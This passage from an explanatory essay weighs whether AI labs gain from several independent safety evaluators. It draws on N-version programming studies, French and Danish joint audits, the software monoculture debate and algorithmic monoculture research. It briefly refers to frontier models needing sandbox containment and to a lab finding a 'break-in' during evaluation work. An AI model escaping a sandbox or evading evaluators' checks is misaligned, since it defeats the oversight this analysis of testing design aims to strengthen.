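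Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this last claim against two sets of data. They started with Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, where a single program failed on average 19 times as often as a vote of three. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst programs one at a time. The ratio first fell to 7, then rose unevenly to 92 when only the best 12 were left, which broadly supports Hatton.

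The other set came from the NASA-led experiment, which ran 20 programs under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. This set showed the reverse pattern. Single programs failed 64 times as often as a vote of three when they failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only about twice as often when they failed on 0.004%.

Littlewood and colleagues admitted that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. They concluded that dependence between versions can fall or rise as the versions improve, so nobody can call diversity cost-effective without measuring it. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, reports that the computer scientist Lui Sha compared spending a limited development budget on one program with splitting it among three, and found that one was almost always better.

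A lab could instead spend the second provider's fee on improving the two checks it already has. If β stayed at 0.5, each check's miss rate would have to fall from 10% to about 3.6% to match the second provider's benefit. That may be possible if the checks miss dangers because of a short time limit, but it is less likely if their designers haven't thought of those dangers.

### Two auditors for one company

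Some countries require joint audits, in which two accounting firms examine the same company's accounts and sign one opinion. France has required them since 1966. Denmark required them for listed companies from 1930 to 2005, according to the International Federation of Accountants' *Joint Audit*. Both countries introduced the requirement to make auditors more competent and more independent (Jemaa, Jeppesen and M'hirsi, 2023, *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits*).

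Researchers have found little sign that the second auditor improves the accounts. *Mandatory joint audit and audit quality* compares the largest French companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. It measures discretionary accruals, accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgement and can be a sign of manipulated profits. The French companies had about the same level as the others. They may have been more likely to narrowly beat a profit target, another possible sign of manipulation. The CFO's *Joint audits* reports that the higher audit fees in France did not come with higher quality, as measured by accruals, though there could be other benefits. The federation calls the research as a whole inconclusive.

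France's audit regulator, H3C, still supports joint audits. Its *Joint audit in France* (2022) argues that they let smaller firms build expertise in specialised markets, which increases competition and makes auditors more independent of their clients. It disputes that joint audits clearly cost more.

The comparison with AI evaluators is imperfect because joint auditors normally divide the work. If one examines the loans and the other the sales, each part of the accounts gets only one check. H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* mentions cases in which an uneven division made the system inefficient, and Danish law had no specific rule on how to share the work. Similarly, a lab that hires one evaluator for hacking and another for biology would be wrong to count two checks, because each area gets only one.

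### The software monoculture debate

Computer security experts have argued about shared suppliers for more than 20 years. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk because one attack could work on most of the world's computers. The report compared this to a crop monoculture, where a single variety is grown and one disease can destroy all of it. Geer lost his job at the security company @Stake after the report came out, according to *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (CIO Insight, 2006).

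In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010), one of Geer's co-authors, still considered monocultures dangerous but found three weaknesses in the argument against them. Computers with the same operating system differ in their settings, updates and defences, so the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of over a billion possible victims. Diversity also requires more expertise, and one system secured by experts is safer than two set up by less skilled staff. Finally, two systems provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and a mixed network gives an attacker more kinds of target.

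Schneier's point about expertise applies to AI testing, where few people can build a sandbox that contains a frontier model. His argument that "two is little better than one" also applies to leaks, because a thief needs only one careless evaluator, just as an attacker needs only one weak computer to enter a network. It does not apply when a dangerous model has to get past every provider's checks, which is why the second provider was worth much more than the third in the worked example.

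In 2006, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to make attacks harder to spread, and Geer claimed "total vindication". A shared evaluation vendor could similarly vary its settings between customers, which would give labs some of the benefit of diversity without a new supplier.

### When a better shared tool makes everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared tool can do harm even in normal times. The usual argument against monoculture is that a shared tool works better in normal times but fails badly in a crisis. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

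If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With a separate, equally accurate ranking, it would get its own first choice, unless the other firm had already hired that person. Under fairly general conditions, this is better on average than getting the algorithm's second choice. So even if the algorithm is slightly more accurate than each firm's own ranking, the two firms together can hire worse people when both use it. Each firm still does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so neither has a reason to switch.

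The hiring result doesn't prove that a shared evaluator makes AI tests less accurate. The firms do worse partly because only one of them can hire each candidate, whereas any number of labs can use the same evaluation. The result about incentives is more relevant, because if every lab sensibly picks the most accurate evaluator on the market, one fault can reach them all.

The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper bound on the total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms act on shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in that setting. It leaves open how large the loss is in several other models.

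### Many evaluators or a few well-funded ones

People who want more evaluators argue that any single organisation has blind spots. OpenAI, for example, describes outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation" and says it supports a diverse group of assessors. Anthropic's experience somewhat supports this argument, since it discovered a fourth break-in only because it was gathering transcripts for METR. In 2023, *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* listed a lack of diversity among evaluators as one of the field's main problems. On this view, an evaluator with no rival also has little reason to improve, and a lab with no alternative can't easily drop it after a serious failure.

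Those who prefer a few strong evaluators answer that safety testing needs rare skills, expensive tasks and very good security, and that dividing these among ten organisations could produce ten weak ones. A small group with stable funding can build better sandboxes, spend longer on each model and report results that readers can compare across labs. Having fewer evaluators also means there are fewer places where a model can leak. Schneier, citing Mark Twain, described the general idea as keeping everything in one place and guarding it.

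A 2023 proposal would bring developers and outside evaluators into one international consortium, partly because evaluators were allocating their effort badly. Members could then agree that two members would test for the most serious dangers, using different methods, and one would test for the rest. But any rule or tool that the whole consortium adopted would become a shared component.

Much of the disagreement is about measurable facts, such as β, the share of misses that today's evaluators have in common. If β is already near 0.1, a new provider could reduce it only slightly, and the money would be better spent on existing providers. If it is near 0.5 because most evaluators use similar tasks and tools, the case for a different kind of evaluator is strong. An experiment with planted hazards could distinguish between these cases.

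The choice also depends on how quickly an existing evaluator improves with more money. The case for relying on a few strong organisations holds only if the gains are large, like the drop from 10% to 3.6% in the earlier example. Labs could test this by giving one evaluator several times its usual time and budget to examine a model with known hazards, and counting how many more it finds.

The two sides also make different assumptions about whether the supply of capable testers can grow. If it can't, a new evaluator has to recruit from existing ones, and all of them end up understaffed. The other possibility is that new contracts train new testers, as the French regulator believes joint audits do for smaller accounting firms. The second provider may then be poor value in its first year but good value by its third, and a lab that judges it on one release would miss the improvement.
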